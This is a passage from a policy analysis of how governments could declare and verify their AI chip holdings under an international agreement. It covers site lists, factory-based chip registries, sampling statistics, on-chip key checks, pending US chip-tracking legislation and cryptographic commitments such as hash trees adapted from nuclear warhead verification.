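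Rules against splitting clusters can partly serve the same purpose. The draft agreement would bar governments from breaking up clusters to escape the threshold. Chips would count as one cluster if they shared a building, worked on the same task over a network or had links between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second. With a similar rule, a minimum of about 1,000 H100-equivalents seems reasonable for a first list of state sites. The list would cover all of Country A's sites and most of Country B's compute, and it would be short enough for inspectors to visit every site.

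A lower minimum would also add entries that outsiders can hardly check. The draft agreement's drafters think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more pessimistic and suggests that searching for data centers may work only above 50,000 chips. Both are expert guesses, since nobody has tested how often a search would succeed.

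The draft agreement also includes an option for governments to declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. The staggered schedule would give intelligence agencies time to improve their searches, but it would also give governments time to move chips into secret sites.

### Domestic rules that ask for site data

Some governments have tried to collect site data from their own companies. A US proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have required the owners of large clusters to report the existence, location and total computing power of each one. The quarterly reports would also have covered clusters the owners planned to acquire in the following six months. The Department of Commerce would have kept the reports confidential.

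The rule never took effect, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as neither enacted nor finalized (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). The rule rested on the executive order of October 2023, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes as "now-repealed". In January 2024, the department did send a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the most capable models.

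It is unclear whether the proposal would have required a national laboratory or the Pentagon to report. According to Steptoe, it would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law and entities located in the United States. That definition does not mention federal agencies. A defense contractor with a large enough cluster would have been covered as a company, even if only the air force used it. The purpose was to inform the government about industry, and officials would have had little need of a rule to learn about their own sites.

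In the European Union, the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use every year. This threshold, roughly the power of 500 H100s, is far lower than the American one. But the directive concerns energy, so operators do not have to separate AI chips from ordinary servers in their reports. It also exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection. Rules like these could help a government list the chips it rents from companies, but it would have to start from its own records for the military sites that rivals care about most.

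## The case for recording every chip

A serial record lets a small team of inspectors test a large declaration. They pick a few dozen chips from the list and ask to see those exact ones, instead of counting every server at every site.

Supporters of serial records also want the records to start at the factory, because a government that writes its own list can leave chips off it. If the factories report their output first, the government has to explain where its chips went.

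### Why track chips instead of buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking chips because they are what an AI agreement regulates. Requiring governments to report every data center above 5 megawatts would cover hundreds or thousands of buildings, some of which run classified government networks. Most would contain no AI chips, since more than 80 percent of data center electricity goes to other kinds of computing. Inspectors who got into such a building would only look for AI chips and ask what the chips were being used for.

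This argument counts more against registers of data centers than against site lists like Country A's, which name only buildings with AI chips in them. But it matters to a defense ministry that runs dozens of ordinary data centers for email, payroll and intelligence files. If a rival suspects that one of them holds undeclared chips, a site list can't settle the question without a visit. A record that tracks every chip from the factory might settle it by showing that all the chips are elsewhere.

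According to the same paper, a state could probably hide clusters of about 5,000 chips from anyone searching for buildings, whereas fewer than 20 factories can make the chips. It still recommends monitoring data centers as well, and suggests that monitoring them alone may be enough where nobody is trying very hard to cheat, as under domestic rules. Rival militaries can't assume that the other side will make so little effort to cheat.

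The advantage shrinks if more countries build advanced factories. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that a few companies' dominance of production is already ending. China makes some of its own AI chips, so foreign monitors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

### A directory that starts at the factory

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a directory of who owns each AI chip. The directory is part of a plan to check rules on AI training, in which inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for traces of forbidden work. The sample is useful only if the inspectors know about all the chips.

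The directory would begin with a count of the chips each factory makes, perhaps using continuous video of the key machines. Factories print chips on silicon wafers, which other plants cut up and package. These plants are more numerous than the factories, so Shavit wants secure transport between the sites and a rule that whoever last held a missing batch is responsible for it. When a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its identifier to that owner, who would have to report any later sale or damage. Random inspections would test whether the directory was accurate. A group of governments would run it on behalf of the rest, much as the IAEA runs nuclear inspections.

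Suppose the directory shows that Country A's ministries own 100,000 chips, and Country A declares 90,000. Comparing the two lists gives the serial numbers of the 10,000 undeclared chips, which neither a national total nor a site list could provide.

Country A could respond by buying chips through a front company. The directory would then list 10,000 chips under the company's name, but inspectors would have no right to see them if the agreement covered only state compute.

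In Baker's stricter version, governments would report the machines that make AI chips as well as the chips themselves. They could keep data-center chips only in factories, data centers, storage facilities and plants that destroy chips, apart from limited time in transit. An inspector who found a rack of H100s in an army barracks could therefore identify a violation without checking serial numbers.

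A government might also build a secret chip factory. Baker would look for it by using satellites and tracking sales of chipmaking equipment, which few companies supply. He counts at least five layers of defense against secret use of large numbers of chips. That count may be too high where a state has its own chip industry, because the same government could deceive the monitors at the factory, during transport and at the data center.

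### The life of one entry

The entry for chip 0417-22-90356 at Site 7 would change several times before the navy got rid of the chip. The entries are invented. Most of the checks below come from Baker.

| Stage | New line in the record | How a government could cheat | How others could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Number assigned, type H100, factory and date | The factory makes more chips than it reports | Counters on the machines, records of materials bought, checks on goods leaving the gate |
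| Transfer | Sold to the navy, shipped 3 March | Part of the shipment goes elsewhere | Video on the route, spot checks on arrival |
| Installation | Site 7, server 212 | The chip runs at an unlisted site | A request to see it at short notice |
| Repair | Failed 9 June, replaced by another chip | Staff write off a working chip as broken | Comparison with normal failure rates |
| Storage | Site 7 storeroom, switched off | Some of the boxes are empty | Opening boxes chosen at random |
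| Destruction | Shredded 2 May, inspector present | Staff shred a dummy and keep the chip | Inspectors and cameras at the shredder |

Baker also suggests that, instead of shredding retired chips under observation, governments could keep them in monitored storage until they were obsolete, when a stolen one would be worth little.

On repairs, Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, Country A would replace about 400 of its 90,000 declared chips a year, or 22 or 23 at each site. If Site 7 alone wrote off 400, inspectors would want to see the discarded chips. But one center's experience is weak evidence for a fixed limit, and newer chips or heavier use could raise the rate.

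An agreement also has to specify which serial numbers to record. A server has a serial number, and so do the circuit boards inside it. If the record used server numbers, the navy could remove eight H100s from a declared server and leave the empty machine in its rack.

### Printed numbers and keys inside the chip

A printed serial number is easy to read and copy. US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle AI servers to China and used non-working replicas to hide that the servers were missing. According to the 2026 indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald describe, the replicas had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

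Someone could also take the identifier off a listed chip and put it on a cheaper or broken one. A government that declares 90,000 serial numbers could also print duplicate labels, since it already has the list. Manufacturers often burn the number into the chip as well, where software can read it. This is harder to fake than a label, but inspectors who read the number off a screen are still trusting the owner's computer.

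A secret key inside the chip provides a better test. Nvidia fuses keys into each H100 during manufacture, as Ansari explains. The check works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer records a public key that matches the chip's secret key.
2. The inspector sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number and returns the signature.
4. The inspector uses the public key to check the signature.

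The inspector sends a new number each time, so a forger can't answer using a photograph of the chip or a recording of an earlier reply. But the check takes longer than reading a label, and it doesn't work on a chip in a box because the chip has to be switched on. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for screening and keys for confirmation.

Shavit notes that hardware-security specialists generally expect an attacker with unlimited physical access to defeat a chip's protections, and a government has unlimited access to its own chips. It could extract a chip's key and put it in another computer, which would respond to checks in the chip's place while the chip ran at a secret site. Shavit proposes inspecting the hardware too, because most such attacks damage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide, especially if it has tamper-evident packaging. To hide 10,000 chips this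 way, Country A would need to extract 10,000 different keys.

A state might find it easier to leave the keys alone and relay the inspector's random number over a network. A dummy server at Site 7 could forward the number to the real chip 50 kilometers away and return the chip's signature. Inspectors can prevent this by unplugging the server from every network before they start.

The manufacturer is a harder problem, because it could keep copies of the keys. A Chinese inspector checking American military chips would rely on records from an American company, and an American inspector checking Huawei chips would have the same worry. Shavit recommends publishing the designs of the security circuits so that governments can look for back doors. Ansari also describes identifiers based on tiny random differences between chips, known as physical unclonable functions, but says they need more research.

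### How many chips to check

Now suppose Country A lists all 100,000 of its chips at the 18 sites, but 10,000 of them are running somewhere else. A randomly chosen chip is in its declared place with probability 0.9, and two are both in place with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. In general, if a fraction f of the listed chips is missing, n random checks find at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n.

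If 10 percent of the chips are missing (f = 0.1), 29 checks give inspectors slightly more than a 95 percent chance of exposing Country A. If only 1 percent are missing, they need 299 checks for about the same chance.

| Missing chips out of 100,000 | Checks for a 90 percent chance | Checks for 95 percent | Checks for 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10 percent) | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1,000 (1 percent) | 230 | 299 | 459 |
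| 100 (0.1 percent) | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Even if each check took half an hour, 29 checks would take less than 15 hours. Counting every server at all 18 sites would take about 375 hours at two minutes a server.

The number of checks depends on the fraction of chips missing, whatever the size of the holding. If an agreement covered all 1,000,000 chips in Country A and 10,000 were missing, the fraction would fall to 1 percent and inspectors would need 299 checks again. Baker considers a much larger case, in which the world has 2.5 billion chips and a serious violation requires between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. Inspectors would need to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detection. He estimates that nuclear inspectors examine about 140,000 inventory items a year.

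Shavit needs larger samples because he wants to know what the chips have been used for. To detect a training run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days, with 90 percent probability, inspectors would have to examine 771 chips a year from an owner of 100,000 H100s. About 314 H100s could complete such a run in a year, so only a tiny share of the chips would carry evidence of it.

These figures hold only if the inspectors choose at random from the whole list. With 29 random picks, they would usually have to visit 14 or 15 of the 18 sites. If they visited only three to save on travel, Country A could take the missing chips from two sites, and inspectors who picked their three sites at random would miss both more than two thirds of the time.

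Inspectors must also give Country A no time to bring the chips back. The 10,000 chips still exist and have the right serial numbers, so an operator with a day's warning could drive the requested ones to Site 7. Inspectors should therefore arrive at short notice, watch the exits and only then say which chips they want to see.

Avellar and Grunewald propose "random return" checks for exported chips. US officials would pick serial numbers at random, and owners would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. The deadline would help to show that a chip was still in the right country, but not whether it had been at a declared site or at a secret one an hour away.

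Baker proposes a minimum holding period, which makes it harder for operators to claim that a chip left the day before inspectors asked to see it. If chips must stay for 30 days after they arrive, and operators must record each departure before the truck leaves, inspectors know which chips have to be in the building when they visit. Baker compares the rule to the IAEA's "mailbox" system, in which plant operators declare material without knowing when inspectors will come, then keep it in place long enough for a surprise visit. He doesn't say how long the period should be. A long one would interfere with genuine moves and repairs, while operators could easily plan around one of a few days.

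### Chips that were never in the record

Suppose instead that Country A never recorded the 10,000 chips. It lists the other 90,000, all in the right place, so f is zero. Inspectors could check 29 chips or all 90,000 and would find nothing wrong.

Checking chips found in the server rooms against the record wouldn't help either, because Country A's unlisted chips are at sites that inspectors don't visit. Only a list from someone other than Country A, such as the factory, would show that those chips exist.

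That leaves the chips that factories sold before tracking began. Analysts can already assign most of the world's AI chips to companies, but only as totals, without serial numbers. Manufacturers presumably know which serial numbers they shipped to their first customers. Chips may then pass through distributors to resellers, which Avellar and Grunewald describe as a scattered network of small firms around the world. US export rules don't generally require owners to keep inventory logs, although foreign data centers with a special pre-approved status must keep them and report twice a year.

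For chips sold before tracking began, the record would be only as complete as each government's baseline declaration. Governments could agree on a deadline for listing old chips, after which any unlisted chip would count as a violation wherever it turned up. This would make it riskier to keep hidden chips but wouldn't reveal where they are.

Chips made before tracking began become a smaller problem as the world's stock grows. If the stock's total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly sales have, and nobody retired any chips, these older chips would provide 40 percent of the world's AI computing power after one year, 16 percent after two and about 6 percent after three. Starting the record early therefore matters more than perfecting it. A government could still use 10,000 old H100s for years, though, and would have a strong incentive to buy them just before tracking began.

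### How ready the tools are in late 2026

Two assessments from 2026 cover most of the tools. Ansari rates mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means the mechanism still needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Avellar and Grunewald consider only methods that could be in place within about a year, and rate each on how established and how effective it is.

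| Tool | Ansari | Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable | Established, high effectiveness |
| Export papers and trade data | Currently deployable | Relatively established, low effectiveness |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Not rated separately, but needed for random returns |
| Random return requests | Not rated | New, high effectiveness |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term in software; needs research for strong tamper resistance | New, high effectiveness |

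Avellar and Grunewald judge these tools against smugglers and the companies that help them. A state hiding its own military chips has more money, more time and control over the buildings, so "high" may be optimistic there. Ansari thinks governments should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, since no chip can be made completely tamper-proof. No government or international body has set up a registry like Shavit's.

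A trusted server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a random number and timing the reply, which the chip signs with its internal key. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Several servers together can narrow down the area. Researchers have built a rudimentary version of this check for the H100.

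An owner can delay a chip's replies to obscure its position, or use a fast private cable to make it seem closer to a server than it is. An attacker could also take over one of the servers. Chips in a warehouse or on a truck can't reply at all, and neither can a military cluster with no internet connection.

For serial records, precision is the bigger limitation. Export officials want to know which country a chip is in, and they can often work that out from delays, but inspectors checking Country A want to know which building it is in. Moving a chip from Site 7 to a secret site 30 kilometers away would change the round trip by about 0.3 milliseconds, which ordinary network variation could easily hide.

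Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that software development would cost under $1 million and servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari estimates less than $1 million over several years for setup and maintenance. Both cite the same earlier analysis by Brass and Aarne, so at least one has probably misread it, but even the higher figure is tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue.

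Nvidia already has a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which checks the identity and location of GPUs in data centers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in AI chips to use the tool. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is about one in 200 of the world's AI chips. Nvidia will also make physical checks after delivery, but it hasn't disclosed any penalties. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the tool is a program on the customer's server that sends data to a platform run by Nvidia, with no GPS unit or off-switch inside the chip. That may be good enough for a cloud company that wants to keep buying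 from Nvidia, but a rival government would trust it much less, because the customer controls the server and Nvidia controls the platform.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 that would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI processors and notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached banned users, according to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026). The bill targets chips that companies export legally and that later end up in China.

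The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act unanimously in March 2026. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defense bill by mid-October. The Senate version includes the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

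*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the start of December lawmakers were circulating revised wording, and the House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final text. The bill had not become law by 3 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass at as much as 65 percent.

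The bill would let companies choose between inspections, sworn statements and signals from the chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). In September, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded that signals would be the cheapest method. Signals are also the hardest to evade, whereas a sworn statement is another unchecked declaration.

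Industry has given mixed messages about whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that the company could comply. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year, under which advanced chips would need a license to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. The current bill would make it possible to locate diverted chips but not to switch them off.

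A related bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their reports of illegal chip exports. The Senate has passed it and sent it to the House, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Whistleblowers could also help find chips missing from serial records, since a technician may know about an unlisted room of chips.

Neither bill would create a record of the US government's own chips. Under the Chip Security Act, Washington could learn where American chips are in other countries, possibly including some that foreign ministries use, but other governments would learn nothing about the chips in American military data centers. A rival that agreed to exchange serial records would still have to get the American records from Washington.

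## The case for moving in stages, with detail sealed now and opened later

A government that will publish only a total today may be willing to list its sites in three years and its chips a few years after that. Supporters of staged declarations want each government to start with the figure its military will accept, then add detail as rivals come to trust each other's numbers and inspectors get better at checking them.

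Moving in stages puts the national total first, and that is the easiest declaration to falsify. Country A could publish a total that was 10,000 chips too low, then spend years preparing a site list and a serial record to match it. A cryptographic commitment would make this harder. On the first day, Country A writes its full serial record, keeps it secret and publishes a short code that fixes its contents. Later it reveals the record a piece at a time, and anyone can use the code to check that each piece was in the original.

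### The four levels proposed for nuclear warheads

In 2003, Fetter set out a sequence of this kind for nuclear warheads. *Nuclear Weapons* (2005), a chapter by a committee of the National Academies, the scientific bodies that advise the US government, has nearly the same four levels.

| Level | Fetter | National Academies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total warheads, total plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and past totals | Total warheads, yearly totals since the first nuclear test, and plans for the next five years |
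| 2 | Warheads by type, delivery system and status | The same, again with past figures and five-year plans |
| 3 | Warheads and material at each facility, with a description of the facility | Warheads at each facility, with site maps, plus the names of facilities that used to hold weapons |
| 4 | Serial number, location and status of each warhead | Serial number, type, location and status of each warhead |

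The committee found no persuasive security reason for the five officially recognized nuclear states to hide their totals. It noted that some official US estimates of Russia's stockpile could be off by as many as 5,000 weapons either way. It thought governments were unlikely to seriously consider level 4, at the other end of the scale, in the near future, but that very deep cuts would require it.

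Fetter argued that trust was not enough for the move to level 3, and that a state should list its warhead sites only once it was confident that its forces could survive an attack on those sites. China and the smaller nuclear states might be relying on others not knowing where their warheads were. He also proposed that the United States and Russia go first, with China, France and Britain giving only general figures until the two largest stockpiles had shrunk. No government has adopted either scheme, and in 1995 Russia declined even to discuss a US draft based on totals.

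### A ladder for compute

Much the same sequence would work for AI chips. The table assumes that Country A publishes the code for its full serial record at step 1 and opens parts of the record afterward.

| Step | What Country A hands over | What rivals can check | What triggers the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One total in H100-equivalents, and the code that seals the full record | The total, roughly, against estimates of the national stock | Every party has published, using the same counting rules |
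| 2 | Totals by chip type and status (running, stored, broken), and purchases by year | Each type and year against manufacturers' sales and export licenses | Each party has hosted a trial inspection at a site it volunteered |
| 3 | The site list, opened a few sites at a time | Buildings by satellite, chip counts by visit | Inspectors have visited every listed site and no shortage remains unexplained |
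| 4 | Entries for the chips that inspectors pick, and eventually the whole record | Whether particular chips are where the record puts them, and whether factory lists agree | None; updates continue |

Step 2 deserves more attention than it usually gets. It reveals little more than a total does, but because analysts estimate sales by chip and year, they could test twenty small figures instead of one large one. The compute equivalent of the five-year plans in the National Academies' scheme is a list of the chips a ministry has ordered but not yet received.

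The triggers are events that both sides can observe. "Sufficient trust" would be a poor trigger, because a government that wanted to stop could always say it didn't have enough. Clean inspections can still lower a rival's suspicion, and the National Academies give a formula for how much they should. If Country B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Country A is cheating, and the inspections would expose cheating nine times out of ten, then a clean result should lower its suspicion to about 1 percent. Starting from 50 percent, the same result lowers it to just under 10 percent, so a more suspicious pair of rivals would need more inspections before each step. The formula covers only cheating that the inspections could expose, so it leaves out chips at unlisted sites.

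Technology is unlikely to delay the later steps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates a registry of chips and their locations as highly feasible within a year. Some agreements could stop at step 3, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats declaring individual chips as helpful for verification but not strictly necessary. Fetter's condition about surviving an attack also applies to AI. A government that ran most of its military AI in three buildings would probably want backups before it disclosed their addresses.

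### How to seal a record

A hash function is a public recipe that turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a US government standard, always produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change gives a very different one. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a SHA-256 hash to the text, or to find two texts with the same hash.

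Country A could therefore hash its serial record and publish the result. When it later hands over the record, Country B can hash it too and compare the two hashes. If Country A had changed even one digit in the meantime, the hashes would differ.

Hashing each entry separately lets Country A open them one at a time, but it also makes them easier to guess. Country B can't reverse a hash, but it can hash possible entries and look for matches. A serial number like 0417-22-90356 has eleven digits, which allows 100 billion possibilities. Suppose Country B suspects 1,000 buildings and assumes that every chip is an H100. That makes 100 trillion possible entries. A good gaming graphics card computes roughly 10 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so it would get through all of them in less than three hours. Country B could compare each guess with every published hash at once, so it would recover the entire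 record, including the addresses, in that time.

The remedy is a salt, a long random number that Country A adds to an entry before hashing it and keeps secret until it opens that entry. A salt of 256 binary digits has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try. Each entry needs its own salt. If all 90,000 shared one, opening a single entry would reveal it, and Country B could go back to guessing the others.

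Fetter's version instead had the two governments exchange complete, encrypted declarations, then release the keys in stages, first for the totals and later for types, facilities and a sample of individual items. The National Academies describe both methods. An encrypted file contains the record, so a rival that keeps the file can read it if the encryption is ever broken. The committee estimated that trying every 128-bit key would stay impractical for another 70 years, even if computers kept doubling in speed every 18 months. A hash is too short to contain the record. If the salt is much longer than the hash (the committee used at least 1,024 bits), any plausible entry could have produced the published hash, so even unlimited computing power could not identify the true one. Hashes are therefore safer for sites that will still be in use decades later.

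### A hash tree for Country A's chips

With a hash tree, Country A can publish a single hash for all 90,000 of its chips instead of one salted hash for each. Here is a tree for four chips, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters.

| Chip | Secret entry | Hash of entry and salt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0417-22-90356, H100, Site 7 | a3f1 |
| 2 | 0417-22-90357, H100, Site 7 | 59c2 |
| 3 | 0417-22-91120, H100, Site 12 | d84e |
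| 4 | 0417-22-91121, H100, Site 12 | 16b7 |

Country A joins the hashes for chips 1 and 2 and hashes the pair, which gives 7be0. It does the same for chips 3 and 4 and gets c095. Then it joins 7be0 and c095 and hashes them to get 2f6d, the root of the tree. It publishes only the root.

Two years later, an inspector asks to see the entry for chip 3.

1. Country A hands over the entry, its salt and two hashes, 16b7 and 7be0.
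2. The inspector hashes the entry with its salt and gets d84e.
3. She joins d84e to 16b7, hashes the pair and gets c095.
4. She joins 7be0 to c095, hashes the pair and gets 2f6d, which matches the published root.

The inspector now knows that the entry for chip 3 was in the original record, and she has learned nothing about where the other three chips are. If Country A had changed "Site 12" to "Site 9", step 2 would have given a different hash, and the result of step 4 would not have matched the root.

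The method scales well. A tree for 90,000 chips has 17 layers of pairs, so opening one entry requires disclosing the entry, its salt and 17 hashes, which together are shorter than most emails.

Random sampling, however, makes it hard to keep locations secret. The 29 random checks that would probably expose a 10 percent shortfall would also reveal most of Country A's 18 sites. A government that wanted to keep its site list sealed until step 3 could not let inspectors open chip records at random before then, unless it sealed each field separately and opened only the chip type. It would probably prefer to open the record site by site.

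### An escrow designed for North Korea

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes how to open a declaration one site at a time, using the example of a possible nuclear agreement with North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of sites and weapons at the start, and North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used for targeting if the talks collapsed. Under the scheme, North Korean diplomats could bring a single hash on a piece of paper, which would commit them to a complete declaration without revealing any of it.

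Their tree has one entry for each of 151,200 points on a grid over North Korea, spaced one minute of latitude and longitude apart (about a mile). They expected the country to have only 100 to 200 sites to declare, so nearly all the entries would record that no site is there.

The empty entries let North Korea prove that a place is not on its list. In the four-chip tree, Country A can prove that a chip is in the record by opening its entry, but it would have to open every entry to prove that a chip is not. Country A could also add extra entries for secret sites and open them only if someone found the sites. With a map, every place has exactly one entry, sealed in advance. If American analysts spot a suspicious building, they send its coordinates and North Korea has to open that entry. If the entry lists the building, both sides wait for its scheduled inspection; otherwise, inspectors make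 a special visit to investigate.

Each site's entry also has layers. The outer layer gives the type of facility, its coordinates and its status. The inner layer gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of material, and North Korea could keep it closed until just before an inspection. The outer layer includes a random number that the inspectors choose, so that North Korea cannot prepare the entry before it receives the number. In a compute declaration, the outer layer for Site 7 might read "naval research center, Building 12, in use" and the inner layer "5,000 H100s in 625 servers".

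Who chooses the order of opening matters a great deal. Philippe and colleagues say the United States would gain more confidence by picking sites at random, while North Korea might prefer to start with sites that are already known. A government with something to hide would open its accurate entries first, so the early inspections would all go well. Challenges also reveal information about the side that makes them, since each set of coordinates shows where its analysts have been looking. Country B could hide its real suspicions among random squares, but Country A would presumably limit how many squares Country B could ask about.

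A large country would need a much bigger tree. The same grid over the mainland United States has more than 5 million points, and a square mile of northern Virginia can hold many data centers. Points one second apart, or about 30 meters, would separate individual buildings but would number around 19 billion. Philippe and colleagues point to other data structures that let a state avoid storing every empty entry. Their paper contains a worked design and sample hashes for an imaginary storage site, but they did not test any of this in the field.

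### Warhead passports

A map of sites at one moment doesn't show how items move. *Step-by-Step Warhead Data Exchange Methodology* (Moon, 2021) proposes giving each nuclear warhead a "passport", a log of its locations, status, repairs and transfers. The two governments would first exchange a hash for each passport, then a new hash after every event. Each new hash would include the previous one, so a state that altered an old entry would break every later link. Each side could occasionally challenge the other to reveal a particular detail, then check it against the hash. The states would reveal only past data, never current or planned movements.

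Much of this was already familiar to the United States and Russia, which had worked together on warhead inventory systems between 1992 and 2013. The format would easily fit chips, with one sealed update for each stage of a chip's life.

*Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System* (Brown, 2023) reports that Moon's team demonstrated the system on 13 December 2022 to 25 people from the White House, other government departments, national laboratories and private organizations. The team had made up 50 realistic passports, half American and half Russian, and 50 sample challenges. Moon compared the challenges to the board game Battleship, in which each answer helps a player choose the next question. A challenger could use old intelligence to pick a question without disclosing what it knew.

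The demonstration showed that the software could process invented data. No Russian officials took part, and nobody had yet tried to defeat the system. Moon said such attempts would probably come after the proof of concept. He acknowledged that the system would track only declared warheads and was not a complete means of verification. He thought it would be difficult for a state to run a second, secret inventory system alongside the official one.

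Perry and Zhukov, who had both worked on the demonstration, turned the idea into a full protocol in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) and published the code. They salt and hash each field of an update separately, then join the hashes in a small tree, so a state can reveal where a warhead was without revealing who was guarding it. Opening one field can still reveal more than that field contains. If Russia learns that a sealed update recorded maintenance in Texas, and the rules bar a warhead from moving between that update and the previous one, it also learns where the warhead was in the previous update.

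They also attach a zero-knowledge proof to every update, a short piece of data that lets Country B confirm that a hidden entry obeys an agreed rule without seeing the entry. For warheads, the rules cover matters such as how long a journey may take and which operations may follow one another. If a blizzard delays a train beyond the permitted time, the state has to flag an exception and explain it. For chips, Country A could prove that it had respected Baker's minimum holding period without revealing where the chip was.

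Perry and Zhukov ran their software on 92 invented Russian cases and 59 American ones. An ordinary rented cloud server took about 37 minutes to prepare each proof, and checking one took less than 25 milliseconds. They calculate that 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would take up 22.3 gigabytes.

Those speeds would be fast enough for chips. If each of Country A's 100,000 chips had four events a year, the country would need about 1,100 proofs a day, which would keep 28 such servers busy around the clock. That is very few servers for a government with 20 data centers, and a more suitable hash function would make the work much faster.

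The choice of hash function is partly political. Perry and Zhukov hash everything twice, once with SHA-256, a US standard, and once with a Russian standard, because neither government trusts the other's. In 2005, the National Academies reported that experts had found no deficiency in SHA-1, an older function. Researchers later produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash. A government that could do this in secret could seal two versions of an entry under one hash, then open whichever suited it. Placing two hashes side by side prevents this as long as one of the functions is sound. It doesn't protect secrecy in the same way, because a leak from either hash would reveal the entry. Philippe and colleagues recommend more elaborate combinations that protect against both problems.

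### Sealing a false record

None of these schemes stops a government from sealing a false record. If Country A leaves its two secret sites out of the tree, the root looks no different from an honest one. Every entry it opens still matches the root, and every proof still passes, because the rules apply only to chips that have entries.

Warheads may be harder to leave out of a declaration than chips. Perry and Zhukov assume that official warhead databases are accurate, partly because a state that kept false books might lose track of a weapon. A ministry that kept 10,000 chips on a separate spreadsheet would not face a comparable danger. It might also lack a single reliable inventory, in which case even an honest government could seal a record full of mistakes.

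The best reply is that an early commitment makes a government decide whether to be completely truthful before it knows what its rivals will find out. A false declaration limits what it can safely say later. The National Academies make this argument for weapons that are not yet subject to any cuts.

Suppose Country A seals its record in January 2027, using a map like the North Korean one, and seals an update every three months. In 2029, a former technician tells Country B about an unlisted site with 5,000 H100s. Without the seals, Country A could add the site to its next list and say it had just opened. With them, Country B can ask to see the entries for that location in the January 2027 record and every update since, and Country A can only open entries that list nothing there. If sales records show that the navy received the chips in 2026, Country A can hardly blame late paperwork. It could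 still claim that the building belongs to a company, but it would have to explain the navy's purchase.

Old records can also help verify declarations. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) point out that a state could use an early commitment to demonstrate a particular weapon's history years later. Fetter would compare past declarations with each other and with archived intelligence, and notes that the IAEA used historical records to help confirm South Africa's declaration of its enriched uranium. Documents sealed at the time would be more convincing than ones a government compiled afterward.

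This reply is sound, but it depends on somebody finding the hidden site, which a seal does not make more likely. It also depends on Country A's cooperation. As the National Academies say of their version, the envelope can be opened only with the help of the party that sealed it. A government facing exposure could leave the agreement or refuse to open an entry. Either would look like an admission, but the government might prefer being suspected to being proved guilty.

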